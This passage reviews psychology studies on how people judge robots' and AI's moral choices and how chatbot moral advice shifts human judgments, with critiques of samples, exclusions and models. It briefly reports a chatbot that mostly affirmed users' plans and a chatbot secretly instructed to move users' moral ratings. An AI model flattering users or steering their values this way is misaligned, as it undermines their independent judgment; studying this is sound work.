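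The experiments in the paper use a similar rescue. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, the boats drift apart, and a lifeguard has time to reach either the two motorboaters or the fisherman. People preferred a robot lifeguard to save the innocent fisherman, but they did not hold a human lifeguard to the same standard. The same pattern appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people.

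When the researchers made all the victims equally innocent or equally culpable, the preference reversed, and people judged the robot more favourably for saving two than for saving one. The paper concludes that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation, and that judgments of the two differ most when the agent breaks that norm. On this account, the demand that a robot save the larger number in the switch case is one example of a wider demand that robots follow the rules.

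This account also makes sense of some results from outside rescue stories. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) describes earlier research in which people accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but objected when a robot nurse did the same. They accepted either nurse's refusal to medicate the patient. If people only wanted robots to produce the best results, they should have been at least as willing to let the robot give the medicine as the human.

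Kneer and Viehoff found that people want an AI to put fairness ahead of total benefit more often than they want a human to. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, one of whom would benefit slightly more. Maximizing total benefit means giving that patient the dose, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer to draw lots so that both patients have a chance.

None of this refutes Myers and Everett, because their surprise ratings measure what people expect a machine to do, and people can expect a choice they would disapprove of.

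### Able to plan, unable to feel

A common explanation for why people expect machines to make the utilitarian choice is that they think machines can plan but can't feel. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds call the ability to plan and act "agency" and the ability to feel things such as pain, fear or guilt "experience". *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) cites earlier research in which people rated humans high on both, and machines middling on agency and low on experience. This view could lead someone to expect a machine to just count lives, since it would have no horror of killing to overcome. Myers and Everett note that Bigman and Gray's 2018 work linked distrust of machines making moral decisions to the same perceived lack of experience.

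Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo tested part of this explanation. Their participants, 625 of whom gave usable answers, read about an agent called Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines described as having or lacking agency and as having or lacking experience. Everyone then read nine short stories in which Alice did something that turned out badly, such as swerving to avoid a falling tree and injuring a pedestrian, and rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was.

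The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much harm and intention contribute to a judgment of wrongness. Their basic equation is

W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI,

where W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention, all on a scale from 0 to 1. (The full version adds a constant or an adjustment for each participant.) The coefficients b₁ and b₂ give the separate weights of harm and intention, and b₃ allows harm to matter more or less depending on how intentional the act seemed. If people judge an agent mainly by results, b₁ should be large.

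People judged machines more by results than they judged humans, especially machines without agency. According to the fitted equations, going from no harm to the greatest possible harm raises the wrongness of an act with the median intention rating (0.2) by about 0.38 for a machine without agency, 0.28 for a machine with agency and 0.25 for a human. Describing the machine as able or unable to feel had no consistent effect.

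Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people give more weight to a machine's intentions when it has agency, but this result is less certain than their finding about harm. They dropped a term from the equation because it was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis, and the result depends on that choice. With the term restored, the difference in the weight given to intentions at a typical level of harm disappears in one version and reverses in the other, while the finding about harm holds in both.

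The experiment gives little support to the idea that people judge machines by results because machines lack feelings. Adding feelings did not reliably change the judgments, but adding the ability to plan brought them closer to judgments of humans. The planning result also runs against the idea that people see a machine as more of a calculator the better it can plan.

But people may judge a machine by its results without expecting it to aim at them, just as we might blame a faulty lift for injuries without supposing that it was trying to do anything. Zhang and colleagues asked how wrong Alice's actions were, not what she would choose. None of their nine stories was a trolley case. The nearest concerned a tsunami heading for a town of 10,000, where Alice could save half the people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving everyone. Both options save 5,000 people on average, so counting lives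 doesn't favour either. The idea that people expect a utilitarian choice because machines can't feel therefore fits what we know but still needs a direct test. An experiment could describe a robot with or without feelings and ask people whether they expect it to pull the lever.

### What the robot looks like

Researchers can also test whether perceived minds matter by showing people photographs of robots, since some robots look more as though they have a mind than others. Such photographs can also evoke the uncanny valley, the unease many people feel at robots that look nearly but not quite human. In Laakasuo's first study, 624 participants saw a picture of a human or of one of four real robots, and rated how much of a mind it seemed to have and how moral, creepy, likeable and trustworthy it seemed. They then read five dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and rated the morality of the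 pictured agent's decisions, which were always utilitarian for some participants and always deontological for the rest.

People rated utilitarian decisions by the two creepiest robots as less moral than the same decisions by a human, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. But they rated deontological decisions by these robots as more moral than a human's. Differences in perceived mind did not explain this, since the effects barely changed when Laakasuo controlled for them. The robot behind much of the effect also seemed to people to have about as much of a mind as two less creepy robots. Controlling for creepiness removed the effect for utilitarian decisions, but not for deontological ones.

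If appearance does change approval in this way, people's approval of a robot's choice depends partly on something unrelated to its reasoning. But the effects were small and most of the p-values lay between .02 and .05, so the study needs repeating. In the second study, 221 visitors to a Finnish library judged decisions by agents with computer-generated faces ranging from human to robot, and the face made no significant difference. Laakasuo thinks the images were not realistic enough to seem uncanny. Malle and Scheutz also got mixed results with the drawings they used for the mine-train dilemma.

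In an exploratory analysis of the first study that bears more directly on expectations, Laakasuo compared how moral each agent seemed at the start with how moral its decisions seemed afterwards. The human's utilitarian decisions fell furthest below his initial rating, and only the creepiest robot's utilitarian decisions matched its initial rating. Laakasuo concludes that people expected such decisions from that robot. That may be so, but participants had given the robot a low rating for how moral it seemed, and had not predicted whether it would sacrifice anyone. Any decision that seemed equally immoral would have matched that rating.

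### From intelligence to morality

People might also credit machines with good judgment because they assume that machines are objective and accurate, and that their output is therefore reliable. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this rule of thumb the machine heuristic. It is useful for arithmetic, but someone might apply it to moral questions without noticing that weighing a life is a different kind of task. This would explain why a person might call a machine's answer to the trolley problem the rational one before hearing any argument for it.

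Neither Myers and Everett nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether their participants held this belief, so the heuristic remains only a possible explanation for moral dilemmas. The trust ratings don't support it, because people who applied the heuristic to moral advice should have trusted the AI advisers more than the human ones, and participants trusted them less. People may still apply it to the part of a dilemma that involves counting.

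Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested more directly whether people infer good judgment from intelligence. In nine studies with 3,895 people in the United Kingdom, they told participants that a machine was intelligent and asked how moral they thought it was. They were interested in the orthogonality thesis, a claim from AI safety research that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. If the thesis is true, a machine's intelligence gives no assurance that it is good.

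In Study 1a, participants read that experts had rated either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom as extremely high or very low in intelligence. On average, participants rated OmegaAI's morality 2.55 out of 7 when it was described as low in intelligence and 3.49 when it was described as high. Tom's average rating was 4.25 in the low condition and 4.85 in the high one. Participants therefore inferred morality from intelligence for both the man and the AI.

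Participants rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI as more intelligent but less moral than the average person. On a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 meant the same as the average person, they gave it +1.55 for intelligence and −0.76 for morality.

"Moral" could mean that the AI understands right and wrong or that it cares about them, and later studies in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* measured these separately. The measure of understanding, called moral competence, covered knowing moral norms, predicting when an action would turn out well or badly, and explaining why it was right or wrong. The measure of caring, called moral motivation, covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The researchers also defined intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, so that the word would not suggest wisdom or kindness.

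Higher intelligence raised ratings of both moral competence and moral motivation, and it raised competence more. These ratings are probably the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring whether people think a machine reasons well about morals. Participants credited a more intelligent AI with better moral reasoning than a less intelligent one, but in Study 2a they rated humans above AI on both competence and motivation. They did not rate AI higher even on understanding and explanation, where its supposed objectivity might have helped.

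The increase in motivation is harder to justify than the increase in competence. A more intelligent machine may well be better at working out what people consider wrong, but it need not be more motivated to avoid it. In Study 2b, participants rated an agent of very low intelligence, then rated it again after a breakthrough made it superhumanly intelligent. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Myers and Everett suggest that people think morality comes naturally to humans, while a machine would have to work it out.

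The wording of the questions may have prompted some of these inferences. Participants in Study 1a got a reminder of OmegaAI's high or low intelligence before answering, and those in Study 3 had to say how much the increase in intelligence had changed other traits. Both encourage people to see a connection they might not otherwise have made. But the low- and high-intelligence groups in Study 1a got the same kind of reminder, so the wording alone can't explain which way the ratings moved.

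The experiments show that describing a machine as more intelligent makes people think it more moral. They don't show whether it also makes people expect the machine to be more utilitarian, because nobody asked participants whether the more intelligent OmegaAI would sacrifice one person to save five. Some participants might think that greater intelligence makes a machine better at calculating how many lives it can save, while others might think it makes the machine better at understanding why the number of lives isn't all that matters.

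The effect of greater intelligence on trust also varied with how capable the AI was at the start. In Study 2b, where OmegaAI began with very low intelligence, trust in it rose by about 2 points out of 7 after the breakthrough. In a pilot study where the AI began as a rudimentary system, no better and sometimes worse than existing ones, trust rose by about 0.4. In another pilot, the AI began as comparable to ChatGPT and became superintelligent. Participants then thought it slightly more moral, but they trusted it slightly less and rated it 0.8 points more dangerous. The studies differed in other ways, so the starting point may not be the only reason. Still, the last pilot most closely matches the situation of someone who already finds a chatbot clever and hears that the next version will be cleverer.

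## Do people change their answer when a machine advises them?

Many people change their answer to a moral dilemma after reading a machine's advice, even though the participants in Myers and Everett's studies trusted AI advisers less than human ones. The proportion who change is less certain. In the best-known experiment, ChatGPT's advice seems to have determined the answers of more than a third of the people who judged the footbridge case, but a similar experiment in Japan found no effect in that case.

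### One chatbot, opposite answers

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran the first of these experiments within weeks of ChatGPT's release (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). On 14 December 2022 they asked the chatbot whether to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying the wording. One prompt was "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" Another asked for the right choice between letting five people die and sacrificing someone else. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some replies and against it in others.

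In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), the computational linguist Pablo Haya explains that a language model builds its reply from words that are probable given the question, so a slight rewording can produce the opposite answer. Chatbots also usually choose among probable words partly at random, so chance may have played a part in which answer a user got.

A week later, Krügel and colleagues showed six of these replies, three for the sacrifice and three against, to people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read one reply and then judged either the switch case or the footbridge case. The replies discussed sacrificing one person for five in general, so the same text could accompany either dilemma. Participants saw the reply attributed either to ChatGPT, described as a chatbot, or only to "a moral advisor". The six replies, two dilemmas and two sources made 24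 conditions.

In the footbridge case, 63% of participants approved of pushing the man when ChatGPT advised the sacrifice, compared with 25% when it advised against it. When the same words were attributed to the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice attributed to either source also shifted judgments in the switch case (p < .001 for both), but it reversed the majority view only in the footbridge case.

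Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot. That is fair for the switch case, but in the footbridge case the gap was 55 points for the moral adviser and 38 for ChatGPT, a difference that only just missed significance (p = .054). Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot may have made some people more resistant, though it clearly didn't make most of them immune. *A moral Turing test*, a study of how people judge moral justifications by humans and language models, also found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whoever actually wrote them.

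### How many people followed the advice

A simple model turns these percentages into an estimate of how many people followed the advice. Suppose a share f of participants adopt whatever answer the advice recommends, and the rest ignore it. Let a be the share of the rest who approve of pushing. Then

approval after advice to push = f + (1 − f)a,

approval after advice against = (1 − f)a.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves f, the share who follow the advice, which is 63 − 25 = 38% for ChatGPT and 72 − 17 = 55% for the moral adviser. The second line then gives a, the opinion of everyone else, which is 0.25/0.62, or about 40%, for ChatGPT and 0.17/0.45, or about 38%, for the moral adviser. People who ignore advice shouldn't care who gave it, so the two estimates of a should be equal, and they nearly are.

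Some people who follow advice in this sense would have given the recommended answer anyway, so following advice doesn't always mean changing one's mind. If the followers would otherwise have thought like everyone else, 40% of them would have approved of pushing. In that case, ChatGPT's advice to push would have changed the answers of about 23 people in every 100, and its advice against pushing would have changed the answers of about 15.

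The 40% figure is doubtful, however, because the model assumes that people are equally ready to follow advice in either direction. People might resist advice to push a man to his death more than advice to leave him alone, or they might follow it more often because fewer of them had already thought of the argument for it. If the share who follow advice can differ by direction, the model has three unknowns but only two equations, so very different values fit the same data. If 25% of people would approve of pushing without advice, then about half of participants followed the advice to push and nobody followed the advice against. If 50% would approve, about a quarter followed the advice to push and half followed the advice against. The experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

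The model also leaves out people who react against advice, and it assumes that everyone else either follows the advice completely or ignores it. People with weak opinions are probably more likely to follow advice, in which case the 40% describes only those who had already made up their minds.

### What participants thought had happened

After giving their judgment, participants said whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, and 80% said yes. Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate the chatbot's influence, but the percentage alone doesn't show that. A 38-point gap between two equal-sized groups means the advice changed the answers of at least 19% of the people in them, close to the 20% of all participants who said they would have judged differently.

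Better evidence comes from the participants who said they would have judged differently without the advice. Krügel and colleagues reversed those participants' answers to estimate how everyone would have judged without it. Because the advice was assigned at random, the corrected answers should have been about the same in both groups if people knew how the advice had affected them. But a clear gap remained in both dilemmas and for both sources (p < .01 each time). The gap shrank only in the footbridge case with the moral adviser, so the correction did not reduce it when the advice came from ChatGPT.

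The gap could have stayed the same size only if about as many of the people who reversed their answers had gone against the advice as had followed it. Some of those who went against it may have felt that the chatbot had put them off an answer they would otherwise have given, but others may have misread the question or clicked without much thought. So the results show that people's reports are a poor guide to what influenced them, but not that everyone sincerely believed they had decided alone.

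Participants also thought other people were easier to sway than they were. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### The participants who dropped out of the count

The largest problem with the experiment is that the published results cover only 767 of the 1,851 people who took part. Krügel and colleagues kept only those who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They announced this rule in advance, so they did not pick it to suit the results. But the questionnaire in an earlier version of the paper, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), shows that participants answered the questions about the adviser and the advice after making their moral judgment. Their judgment could therefore affect whether they stayed in the sample.

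Excluding participants who misremember the advice could make it seem more influential than it was, because people may remember advice better when it agrees with them. Suppose the advice influenced nobody, and 40% of people approved of pushing whichever advice they read. Suppose also that 60% of those who agreed with the advice remembered it correctly, but only 30% of those who disagreed did. Among 1,000 people advised to push, 240 of the 400 who approved and 180 of the 600 who disapproved would stay in the sample, so approval would appear to be 57%. Among 1,000 people advised against pushing, 120 who approved and 360 who disapproved would stay, so approval would appear to be 25%. The sample would include 45% of participants and show a 32-point gap even though the advice had no influence.

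The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that memory worked this way in the experiment. Most of the excluded people may instead have barely read the advice. Leaving them out would then give a fair picture of attentive readers but overstate the effect on participants as a whole. If the advice influenced none of the excluded people and they were spread evenly across the conditions, the gap for ChatGPT among all 1,851 participants would be about 16 points instead of 38. Comparing everyone who took part would avoid both problems.

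### An algorithm that learned from criminals

Participants in the 2023 experiment had little reason to distrust ChatGPT, since they saw only one of its answers. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports earlier experiments that gave people a reason to distrust their adviser, with 1,593 participants whose data were usable. The dilemmas were about loyalty instead of trolleys. A recruiter had to choose between a friend and a better-qualified stranger, a prosecutor had to decide whether to raid a friend's firm or a stranger's, and a health official had one place to fill on a waiting list for kidneys. An adviser said either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was not. Participants then used a slider to show which way they leaned.

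Each participant read that the advice came from an impartial human, a convicted criminal, or an algorithm. Some of those advised by the algorithm read that it imitated the judgments of impartial humans, others that it imitated those of convicted criminals, and others that nobody knew what it based its advice on. The table shows how many people leaned towards the friend.

| Adviser | Advice against favouring the friend | Advice that it is acceptable | Difference, in points |
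|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% | 20 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% | 11 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% | 21 |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% | −1 |

People ignored the criminal's advice but followed the algorithm that imitated criminals about as much as they followed an impartial human. Advice from the algorithm with an unknown basis had a borderline effect on which side people chose (p = .058) but a clear effect on their slider positions. As in the later experiment, about three-quarters of participants said they would have judged the same without the advice, while more than half thought most other people would have judged differently without it.

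This is stronger evidence of over-trust than the 2023 experiment, because the advice influenced participants even though they had been warned. Exclusions are also less of a problem, since about four-fifths of the participants passed the comprehension check. But the most striking comparison was not properly randomized. Krügel and colleagues ran the criminal algorithm conditions first and the human criminal conditions later, and men made up about 40% of the first sample and 63% of the second. Adjusting for sex, age and attitudes to AI left the result much the same, but it can't rule out other differences between the samples.

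It is also unclear how participants understood the algorithm. Krügel and colleagues assumed that people would distrust it because they would distrust a criminal, but some participants may have supposed that nobody would offer them a moral adviser without checking that it worked. These participants would still have trusted the algorithm too readily, but because they trusted its supplier, not because they thought a machine could turn criminals' judgments into good advice.

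### The missing group without advice

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) repeated the trolley experiment in Japan and added a group of 111 people who received no advice. Of these, 50.5% approved of pulling the lever and 22.5% approved of pushing the man. A second survey a few weeks later gave 1,814 other people one of four tasks each, including the two trolley cases. They read advice written by GPT-4, a later model behind ChatGPT, and the survey attributed this advice either to ChatGPT or to an expert in morality.

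People's answers moved towards the advice in the switch case, whichever source the survey named, but the advice made no significant difference in the footbridge case (p = .31). Each condition had about 113 people, so a gap close to the 38 points in the American experiment would have been obvious.

Ikeda suggests that reasoned advice may not work on a judgment driven by strong negative feelings, or that Japanese people may be especially hard to talk into pushing someone. The difference may also come partly from the exclusions. Ikeda analysed the answers of all 1,814 people, including those who misremembered the advice. If dropping such people had inflated the American result, we would expect a weaker effect in Ikeda's study. But that can't fully explain the difference, because the advice still worked in the switch case. An experiment with 1,269 people, reported in *Justification optional*,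 also found that ChatGPT's advice can influence moral judgments, with or without reasons.

The answers Ikeda's participants gave without advice also affect how to interpret the 40% estimate. If Americans without advice approved of pushing as rarely as these Japanese participants did, ChatGPT's advice against pushing would have changed almost nothing in the 2023 experiment, and nearly all the influence would have come from its advice to push. But the Japanese figure can't simply replace the missing American one. The comparison within Japan is also imperfect, because the participants without advice took a separate survey and answered all four tasks instead of one.

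*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same people before and after the advice, so it didn't need a comparison group from another study. The participants were 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. At first, 65% approved of pulling the lever and 27% of pushing the man. Each participant then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again. About 32% changed their answer in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case.

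These results make it less likely that Japanese people can't be persuaded about the footbridge. Only 35 of the 130 initially approved of pushing, and 48 switched sides, so at least 13 moved from opposing the push to approving it. The difference from Ikeda's result may have more to do with how the advice was given. Ikeda's participants read a short comment online before they answered, while Tamura's heard an experimenter remind them of their answer and read out a rebuttal with five arguments against it.

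That setting probably raised the number of reversals, since some participants may have felt that the experimenter expected them to reconsider. No group answered twice without reading a counterargument. A person could also switch sides by moving one step on the six-point scale, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". There was no human adviser for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depended on ChatGPT and how much on reading a decent argument.

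People who found the dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment in both cases, and those who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it in the switch case. Trust in AI did not predict reversals in either case. Ikeda also found no link between trust in AI and saying that the advice had changed one's answer, although people who worried about making wrong decisions were more likely to say that it had. Both studies fit the view that people rely on a chatbot when they are unsure of themselves, whatever they think of AI in general.

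In a dissertation, Wolff also asked people to decide before and after receiving advice. Those who had first made the utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma were particularly likely to abandon it when the advice opposed it. AI and human advice had similar effects across the dissertation's four studies.

### Robots, voices and longer acquaintance

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested moral advice from a familiar adviser rather than one block of text from an unfamiliar chatbot. The participants were 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser on command exercises. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war, with five options ranging from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest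 total deaths.

After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answer. The first round of advice had not given these cadets a settled new view, though they may also have felt that they were supposed to keep adjusting because they faced the same question three times in a row.

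Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of an AI with that of a group. In Moscow, 165 people judged 18 dilemmas based on the trolley problem, some alone and others after hearing answers that mostly went against common opinion. The answers came from either six actors on a video call or a synthetic voice that participants believed was an AI. The voice either gave only its answers or added a sentence or two of justification. The researchers report that the AI that justified its answers influenced people about as much as the group did, and that the AI that gave only answers influenced them much less.

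That comparison is hard to rely on because the paper's score measures distance from the answers of people who judged alone, yet counts a smaller distance as more conformity. Another result from the same experiment is easier to interpret. Participants spoke their answers aloud and also wrote them down privately. With the crowd, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3% for either version of the AI. People publicly agreed with the crowd when they privately disagreed, but they seem to have felt no need to do this with the AI, so when they did go along with it, they probably agreed with it.

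### Talking to newer chatbots

OpenAI has replaced the ChatGPT of December 2022, and later models answer the trolley problem differently. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked o1-mini, a 2024 model, 1,000 times whether to pull the lever, and it answered yes 99% of the time. A chatbot that nearly always gives the same answer would push all its users in the same direction, whereas one that argues both ways pushes some users towards each answer, so much of its influence on public opinion cancels out.

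People can now also argue with the machine that advises them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then talked to a chatbot about eight of these acts. For four of them, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for a lower rating if the person's first rating was above the midpoint, and for a higher one if it was below. For the other four, the chatbot talked about things unrelated to morals.

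When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only about half of the participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations, and people found the two kinds of chatbot equally convincing.

Some movement towards the middle would have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, since the ratings for those acts were close to the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation for the change. But the sample was small, and disapproving slightly less of nepotism is a much smaller change than agreeing to push someone off a bridge.

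A larger experiment with a much newer chatbot found no effect on what people did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave people in an online study a real chance to win £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some with another participant, and some with nobody. On average, people gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

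The participants nevertheless rated the chatbot as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, both by a large margin of nearly a full standard deviation. This contrasts with Myers and Everett's results, perhaps because these participants had a real conversation to judge, or because the choice was about money instead of killing. The human advisers in this study were also ordinary participants who wrote far less than the chatbot, rather than experts who gave the same advice.

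The null result leaves open whether people would follow a chatbot that gave firm advice. Maier and colleagues did not script the chatbot's advice, and it mostly went along with the user. It affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and when it suggested an amount, its average of £36.70 was almost the same as theirs. When the researchers gave the model the donation decision directly, outside a conversation, it donated the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. Advice to do the same would have properly tested whether people follow a machine at their own expense, but the chatbot typically gave participants very different advice.

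## Why do people follow advice that gives them no reason?

In the footbridge case, ChatGPT's advice changes people's answers at least as much without an argument as with one. Krügel and colleagues found this in a May 2023 experiment with 1,269 people, since published in a journal as *Justification optional*. The table shows how many participants approved of pushing the man after reading advice from ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser.

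| Adviser | Argument included | Approval after advice to sacrifice | Approval after advice against | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The gap was wider without the arguments, by 11 points for ChatGPT and 2 points for the moral adviser, though differences of this size could easily be due to chance. If the arguments had persuaded people, the gap should have been narrower without them. Assuming the eight groups were of equal size, adding an argument changed the gap by about −6 points, give or take 9, averaged over both advisers. The arguments can therefore have added about 3 points at most to a gap of more than 50.

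The participants may still have had reasons. The main arguments about the footbridge dilemma are easy to think of, and a bare "yes" or "no" may have been enough to bring one to mind.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran a similar test on 663 people in the United Kingdom, using everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a 100-point slider to show what they thought the person should do. They then asked a chatbot their own questions and got sensible answers. Finally, they saw the dilemma again with a recommendation to take the selfish option.

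Some participants read the recommendation with decent reasons, for instance that the uncle would probably understand. Others read it with a neutral summary of the dilemma, which made the text about as long but added no reasons. The rest read it with absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The recommendation without reasons moved the average answer about 7 points towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved it about 7 points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this second result and advise caution about it. People therefore read the advice closely enough to notice nonsense. Landes and colleagues think people ask only whether advice seems good enough, and follow it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

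They also conclude that good reasons persuaded no better than none, but the published averages imply that answers moved about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. The difference is not significant, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to +7 points, so good reasons may have helped a little, though most of the effect appeared without them.

### What the explanations predict

A person might follow a recommendation that gives no reason because she believes the machine reasons better than she does. She might find the choice painful and accept any answer that ends it, or she might want to share responsibility for the man's death with the adviser. The advice might also sway her without her knowing why, and she might justify her answer afterwards by deciding that the adviser was competent.

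| Explanation | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| Belief in the machine's superior reasoning | A machine moves people more than a human does, and a machine with a good record moves them more than one with a bad record |
| Relief from a painful choice | People follow advice more when the choice is hard, and find it easier to decide once they have advice |
| Shifting responsibility | People feel less responsible after taking advice, and want it more when the consequences are real |
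| Justification after the fact | People think better of an adviser or its arguments because they have followed the advice |

None of these explanations requires the advice to contain an argument, so we can't use the finding that arguments add little to choose between them. Krügel and colleagues prefer the explanation that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, which people may justify afterward, but their experiment did not test this directly. They collected ratings of the adviser's authority and the advice's plausibility, but these are hard to interpret because someone who has just followed advice has a motive to call it plausible.

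### Belief in a better reasoner

The comparison between ChatGPT and the moral adviser counts against the idea that people follow machines because they think machines reason better. The gap was about 10 points smaller for ChatGPT on average, a borderline statistically significant difference, and the same researchers' 2023 experiment also found a smaller gap for ChatGPT in the footbridge case. If people thought ChatGPT reasoned better, its advice should have influenced them more than the moral adviser's. They may still have thought it reasoned well enough to follow, as they would a competent human.

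Another experiment by Landes and colleagues makes even that less likely. They gave 490 people a chatbot secretly instructed to answer either well or uselessly. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless chatbot's quality at −33 and the good one's at 38.

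Both chatbots then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma that participants had already answered. Some participants got advice to be selfish and others to be generous. This moved the two groups' answers about 24 points apart when the advice came from the good chatbot and 29 points apart when it came from the useless one. The difference between the chatbots could be due to chance (p = .30), and there was no sign that a good record made advice more persuasive.

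These dilemmas were about laptops and used cars, and people might check an adviser's record more carefully before agreeing to kill someone. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites healthcare research suggesting that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations when it seems intelligent, an impression its voice can help create.

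### Relief from the dilemma

People seem to rely on others more when a choice is hard. In Tamura and colleagues' study, those who found the trolley dilemmas difficult were more likely to reverse their answers. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found a similar pattern when they let people hand over a decision about whether a real donation would buy a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. In their larger study, 17% of those who found the choice very easy handed it over, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult.

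That fits the idea of relief, but uncertainty is a simpler explanation that also fits. A small influence can sway someone who is almost evenly torn, and she has more reason to want a second opinion than someone who is sure. She may follow advice for that reason, even if deciding for herself wouldn't distress her.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) measured more directly whether advice brings relief. The 1,168 participants, mostly German university students, faced nine choices that ranged from taking a train or a bus to sacrificing someone in a lifeboat. Some got advice with a short explanation, and others got no advice. After each choice, they rated how easy it was, how certain they were and how responsible they felt.

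Advice had no significant effect on people's certainty or, across all the dilemmas, on how easy they found the decision. In the hardest dilemmas it had a barely significant effect on ease (p = .046), but the dissertation is inconsistent about the direction. Advice made the decision harder according to the results section, but easier according to the discussion. With so many tests and no correction for their number, this is weak evidence either way.

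Wolff also found that advice to take the deontological option raised the odds of choosing it by about three-quarters, while utilitarian advice had no significant effect. If people only wanted a way out of the dilemma, we might expect them to follow either recommendation. Wolff suggests that explaining utilitarian advice draws attention to the harm it involves and so makes people resist it. In the footbridge experiment, approval after ChatGPT's advice to sacrifice was lower with an argument (70%) than without (77%), but that difference could be due to chance. Wolff's study included no unexplained advice for comparison, and it pooled the life-and-death dilemmas with choices such as whether to take the train or the bus, where the label "deontological" means little.

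The strongest evidence against relief as a complete explanation comes from the earlier loyalty dilemmas, in which people ignored advice from a convicted criminal even though following it would have ended the dilemma as quickly as following anyone else's. People who want relief apparently still want it from a source they can respect. A cleaner test would be to see whether participants move towards an answer selected by a coin toss they have watched. If they did, they could not be treating the result as evidence, and relief would be a much better explanation.

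### Sharing the responsibility

There is better evidence that people use machines to shift responsibility, but it comes mostly from studies in which people hand over a decision rather than receive advice. In Hüholt and Szech's larger study, 28% of people handed over the donation choice when an AI could make it, compared with 18% when another participant could. On a five-point scale, those who handed it over rated their own responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower than those who decided for themselves, and the difference was about a quarter of a point larger when they handed it to an AI.

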